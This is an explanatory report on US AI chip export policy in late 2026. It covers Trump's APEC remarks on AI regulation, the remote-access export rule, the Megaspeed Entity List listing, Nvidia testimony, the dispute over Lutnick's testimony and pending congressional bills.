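Trump reached Shenzhen on November 18 for the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies. In a Fox News interview broadcast that day, he said he and Xi had talked "the whole evening" over dinner and that AI had come up. *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, also reports that he said he hadn't heard Alice Huang was a spy. That is hard to reconcile with the reports that Rubio warned him about her in May.

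Bessent and Rubio, who head the two organizations that Commerce had credited with the rule, sat beside Trump at the formal meeting with Xi the next afternoon. Trump called Xi a friend and said that while the two of them were in charge, "we'll never have a problem", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). According to the Chinese government's summary, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI. Xi said the two countries should manage any disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately.

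The remarks that China Money Network quotes from the meeting don't mention chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. There is no public sign that Trump offered to give up the rule or argued for it.

Trump's distance from the rule may have helped both governments. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that officials in Beijing partly blame the new restrictions on divisions inside the administration, which gives China a reason to protect its relationship with the president. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. Trump had encouraged that view on November 16 by presenting tough restrictions as something other people wanted.

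### The APEC speech

Trump made the "stifle" remark at the APEC leaders' plenary session on the morning of Thursday, November 19, between the dinner and the formal talks. He said AI was "almost completely good" but its bad side needed careful management, and then said what the United States would oppose.

News organizations report a key word in that sentence differently. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House press pool reports, has the same wording. *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (2026), by the Taiwanese journalist 楊, relays an Epoch Times report that he opposed "strict" regulation, which is closer to "robust" than to the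 alternative.

The alternative, "globalist", appears in Castillo and Kurtenbach's Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). A Turkish translation of the whole sentence in Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) also has "globalist".

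No official transcript has surfaced. "Globalist" and "robust" sound somewhat alike when spoken quickly, so one version is probably a mishearing. "Globalist" is more likely to be right, because three large American news organizations reported it and it is one of Trump's favorite insults. The "robust" reports could all come from one pool reporter's notes. The number of outlets isn't decisive, though, because reporters covering a closed meeting often share material.

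The difference affects what Trump was rejecting. "Robust regulation" would include a strict American law, while "globalist regulation" suggests rules from an international body. Both versions end with a much broader phrase that covers anything that would control and stifle the technology.

The setting also favors the international meaning. Reuters' *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025) reports that Xi pushed for a global body to govern AI at the previous APEC summit, and that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Xi was now the host, and according to IANS, he called for more regional cooperation on data governance and announced that China would set up institutions for digital technology and cross-border data flows. The summit would have been a good occasion for an American president to warn other governments against following China's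 lead on AI rules.

Trump does accept some agreements with other governments about AI. During Xi's visit to the United States in late September, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the channel can't impose requirements on American companies.

### What Trump had said before about stifling AI

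Trump had also used the word "stifle" before. On September 29, he unveiled America.gov, a government chatbot that helps people use public services. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said.

Trump was responding to pressure to slow down AI development, not to an argument about exports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged the leading AI companies that month to slow down, and OpenAI had just said it would pause training its latest model, according to WDBO's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei and other executives were due to have lunch with Trump that day.

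By the evening, Trump and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord was voluntary, as the headline of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates. Because the companies had agreed to the reviews, Trump could endorse them on the same day he promised not to limit AI.

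Two weeks before that, he had been more dismissive. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for stronger guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". By early November he had softened. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

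That condition explains his position better than the word "stifle" does. Trump objects to limits that could make the United States lose its lead, but he tolerates some that wouldn't. A control that slows Chinese companies easily passes that test, at least if it doesn't make American companies lose too much business.

### Does the speech contradict the rule?

People use "AI regulation" for several policies that work in different ways and affect different people.

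| Policy | What it restricts | Example | Trump's position at APEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI development | What companies may build and release, and what tests they must do | A law requiring safety tests before release | Opposed, most clearly if he said "robust" |
| International AI governance | The same activities, through a treaty or a global body | The body that Xi proposed in 2025 | Opposed, most clearly if he said "globalist" |
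| Chip export controls | Who may obtain or use American chips | The November 2026 rule | No mention in the reported remarks |

Trump's speech fits the rule if he was promising that nobody would limit what American developers build, because the rule sets no such limit. An AI company in California can train any model it likes, and it may find chips easier to get if Chinese companies rent fewer of them. ABC News similarly describes the speech as a rejection of attempts to control or stifle the development of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. IANS notes that Trump didn't name any rule he wanted to withdraw.

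Later events also support this reading. Trump spoke on Wednesday evening, Washington time, and the Federal Register published the rule on Thursday, so he had a chance to stop it if he meant to disown it. On Friday, after returning from several days of travel with the president, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He showed no sign of thinking the policy had changed.

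On the other side, one can argue that Trump's words, taken literally, conflict with the rule. He opposed "anything to control" AI, and the rule is an export control meant to hold back AI development, though only in certain countries. Bloomberg pointed to the tension, reporting that Trump gave his warning "even as" his government was imposing new restrictions on access to the technology.

Trump's audience included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all APEC members, and the rule had just made it harder for their companies to buy advanced chips, whoever their customers were. Malaysia is in a strange position because, according to 楊, the United States is also promoting American AI there through its "SI Exports Program". A Malaysian official could reasonably have asked why a global body's rules would stifle AI when Washington's license requirements would not.

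The administration also can't say that export controls are a completely separate subject. When Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on chips, in May 2025, it said in a press release that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The administration complained that the rule burdened American companies and friendly countries. The November rule does some of that too, though it is much narrower.

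The full wording still favors reading the speech and the rule as compatible. In both versions of the sentence, Trump wanted to protect the technology, and the surrounding lines were about its potential, its dangers and American leadership. He said nothing about who should have access to chips. If he said "globalist", the case is even stronger, since a rule that the United States imposes by itself is the opposite of global governance. The speech conflicts with the rule only if one takes "anything to control" AI literally and applies it to everyone, including Chinese companies, whose growth Trump has never suggested he wants to protect.

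Trump's comments on November 16 are a greater threat to the rule. He was talking about chips, and he treated the arguments for and against restricting them as equally good. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case, so a president worried about a "blow-up with China" could have it approve Chinese tenants generously without changing the regulation.

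## Who controls chip export policy now?

As of December 8, 2026, the Commerce Department still runs chip export policy day to day. Howard Lutnick remains secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a license under a rule it credited to others. Trump can overrule both men, and Congress can overrule all three by passing a law. It is close to doing so on the sale of Nvidia's newer chips to China.

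### How Commerce can tighten or loosen the rule

Licensing decisions matter most, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will make them case by case. The rule will be little more than paperwork if the bureau approves most data centers with Chinese tenants, but it will work like a ban if the bureau refuses most of them. Treasury normally has no part in those reviews.

No license decision, amendment or new guidance under the rule had become public by December 8. Individual decisions may never be published, because the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license applications confidential. Congress can find out more than the public can. In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information about the administration's enforcement of AI chip controls, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

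BIS can also change the rule's effect by delaying licenses or by not enforcing the license deadline. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies need a license by February 17, and in late November a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply. If applications are still pending at the deadline, operators will have to drop their Chinese tenants or risk the "future export restrictions" mentioned in the rule. But if BIS doesn't enforce the deadline, the tenants can stay.

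BIS guidance could matter almost as much. The threshold counts the computing power of "linked" data centers together, so a broad reading of that word would stop operators from staying under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer over several small sites. BIS can publish its reading on its website without amending the regulation, as it did in May to settle the dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

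Lutnick can put more countries under the stricter license requirement after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both jobs, so Lutnick has to consult only him.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also suspend a rule without repealing it, and that same month it extended the suspension of another export rule. After Trump's truce with Xi, BIS had paused its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of that pause from November 9 to January 10, 2027, and BIS did not ask for public comment. The bureau could pause the remote access rule just as easily if Trump wanted to offer Beijing something.

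### The Megaspeed listing

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, one week after it released the remote access rule. December reports of a delay in blacklisting the company refer to the time Commerce had taken to list it.

BIS announced the decision in a final rule, which the Federal Register put on public display that day. Revell (2026) reported it the same afternoon in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The Federal Register scheduled formal publication for November 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). But BIS applied the listing from November 23, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

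The rule covers seven companies:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions
- **Malaysia:** MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix, apparently the subsidiary that some press reports call Speedmatric
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and the other six as affiliates of Megaspeed.

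Sellers now need a license to supply these companies with anything the export regulations cover, including ordinary servers and spare parts as well as AI chips. BIS will refuse applications by default. The listing is much stricter than the remote access rule, which covers only advanced chips and leaves the outcome of each application open. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing mainly affects server makers, distributors and other sellers that were not bound by Nvidia's internal list. The listing doesn't take away chips Megaspeed already has.

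The government's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny points out, the government doesn't claim in the rule that any diversion occurred. It can list a company on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. Megaspeed still denies wrongdoing.

The listing went through the End-User Review Committee, which can remove a company only by unanimous vote. Lutnick therefore couldn't reverse the decision without the other departments' agreement, unless Trump intervened. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing applies only to the companies it names. A new Megaspeed subsidiary would not automatically be covered, although a careful seller would treat the connection as a warning sign.

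These appear to be the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, so BIS ended its freeze without listing anyone in China. That is more consistent with Trump wanting to protect the truce than with the hawks having taken over export policy.

The timing also helps explain the earlier delay. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but it completed the listing once the president and the public were paying attention, 18 days after Trump reportedly told his cabinet to "get it done" and 10 days after Scott Bessent complained on television. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official quoted in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman 2026), thinks Commerce should have listed the company when the investigation began. He said it would be unusual for the department to disregard other agencies' advice on such a case.

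The Justice Department's investigation was still under way on November 10, and Commerce listed the company two weeks later. A fear of alerting suspects during a criminal investigation, one possible reason to wait, therefore may not explain the delay.

### Reactions abroad and at Nvidia

Beijing's clearest objection to new American chip controls came in July, before the November rule, and concerned measures in Congress. Lawmakers had moved to attach three export control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That objection can't show how Beijing will respond to the rule, but China has good reason to worry more about the measures in Congress. Trump could relax a regulation during trade talks, but he could relax a law only if Congress had given him that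 power.

The most visible effects so far in the five countries that the rule names are commercial. For example, Nvidia reportedly blocked server orders in all of them but Brazil. The five governments have reason to be careful about complaining, since the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore is still on the list even though it helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025.

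Nvidia has had to defend itself while adapting to the rule. On November 23, the day of the Megaspeed listing, it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he resigned. On December 1, Rubio said Nvidia had promised to cooperate fully with any inquiry into chip diversion, according to IANS's *Senate Banking chair says US Commerce Secretary reversed on Nvidia hearing* (2026).

Huang spent that day privately answering questions from the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. On December 3 he was the only witness at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026) reports that the two sessions lasted about 15 hours in total. It also reports that Huang acknowledged computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China but said he didn't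 believe Megaspeed had diverted any.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified for about 10 hours on December 2, and the committees released the transcript on December 7. He said he had contacted BIS after learning that Singapore's authorities had questioned Alice Huang, to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He also said he didn't believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing of Megaspeed.

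Teter reportedly told the agents at the time that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them, but Teter's account doesn't settle whether Kessler had. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand. Both statements could be true if Kessler said something vague that Teter took as permission.

### The fight over Lutnick's testimony

Republicans in Congress have praised the new rule but criticized the Commerce Department, which issued it. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on November 16 as an "important step" toward closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department and asked why it had taken a public scandal for it to act against Megaspeed.

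Democrats had made similar complaints earlier. In a letter released on the day of the rule, Senator Maria Cantwell told Lutnick that the United States couldn't keep its lead in AI if his department didn't enforce its own controls, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). In a November 19 letter, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked him whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the Megaspeed investigation, and whether he had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia.

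By November 13, Lutnick had agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. On December 1, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, announced that Lutnick had changed his mind. Scott called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. He told Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and asked Kessler to appear on December 10 instead.

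Scott needed either Warren's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). His threat was credible because another Republican on the committee, John Kennedy, had already promised to vote for one. Republicans have only a narrow majority, so Scott and Kennedy could probably have won a vote with the Democrats' support.

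On the afternoon of December 2, Commerce offered a compromise in which Lutnick would give a private interview under oath on December 17, with a transcript to follow. Hours later Lutnick went further, writing on social media, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide," according to IANS's *US Commerce Secretary agrees to Dec 17 Senate Banking appearance* (2026). Scott credited his own repeated subpoena threats, including one that afternoon. On December 3, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed the public hearing and said Lutnick had agreed to it "voluntarily".

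Cantwell wants the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department, to hold the hearing jointly with the Senate Banking Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). Whether or not the hearing is joint, senators could ask Lutnick who drafted the remote access rule and who ordered him to issue it, but the questions lawmakers have announced mostly concern Megaspeed and Nvidia.

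### Bills that would change who decides

Several proposals would limit Commerce's discretion, but they are at very different stages.

| Proposal | What it would change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defense bill, as of December 4 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce explicit legal power over remote access | House passed it; Senate had not, as of mid-November |
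| Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act | Speed up Entity List decisions | Introduced in the Senate on June 18 |
| Withholding money from Commerce | Put pressure on Lutnick without changing his legal powers | Threat by Senator Chris Van Hollen, as of December 6 |
| Taking export powers from Lutnick | Give his decisions to someone else | An idea that lawmakers had raised, as of December 7 |

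The AI Overwatch Act has come furthest because lawmakers plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and he gave it on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). This was the first time he had signaled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The other two bills in the package are probably the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which lawmakers were already trying to add in July.

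China already can't normally buy Blackwell chips such as the B200, so the ban would mainly change who can make an exception. Under current law, Trump could offer those chips to Xi in trade talks and tell Commerce to approve the licenses. If the ban passed as Faisal describes it, Trump would lose that option for at least 18 months. Commerce could still license the older H200 case by case.

The ban isn't law yet. The text of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and had no bill number at that point. None of its nine divisions is devoted to export controls, so any chip measures would have to be in a broader division, such as the one for "other matters". Both chambers must still pass the bill, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. He vetoed an earlier defense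 bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The Remote Access Security Act would instead expand Commerce's authority by letting BIS regulate remote access to chips directly. BIS had to build the November rule around chip shipments because it had long held that renting out computing power isn't an export. The act would weaken the argument in court that Commerce exceeded its powers, but Commerce would still decide which licenses to grant and could apply the rule leniently.

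The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act addresses the kind of delay that the Megaspeed case exposed. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the bill to speed up consideration of proposed additions to and removals from the list. They introduced it months before Bessent complained that Commerce had "the pen".

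### Lutnick's position

On December 7, a White House official told Newsweek that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary". The official praised Lutnick for championing the president's trade and tariff policies, but that praise did not directly defend his record on chips. Three weeks earlier, Trump had said that Lutnick "might have delayed" action on Megaspeed.

Some lawmakers have suggested removing Lutnick from office, but Congress would have to impeach him, and conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. Permanently taking away his export powers would also be difficult, because Congress gave them to the commerce secretary by law and would have to change that law. Trump can more easily dismiss Lutnick or tell him what to decide, as he reportedly did on November 5.

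Lutnick will face more pressure in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and can schedule hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Van Hollen, who says he is prepared to withhold money from Commerce, is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that handles its budget. But Democrats won't have enough votes to override a veto, so they would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to move export licensing out of Commerce.
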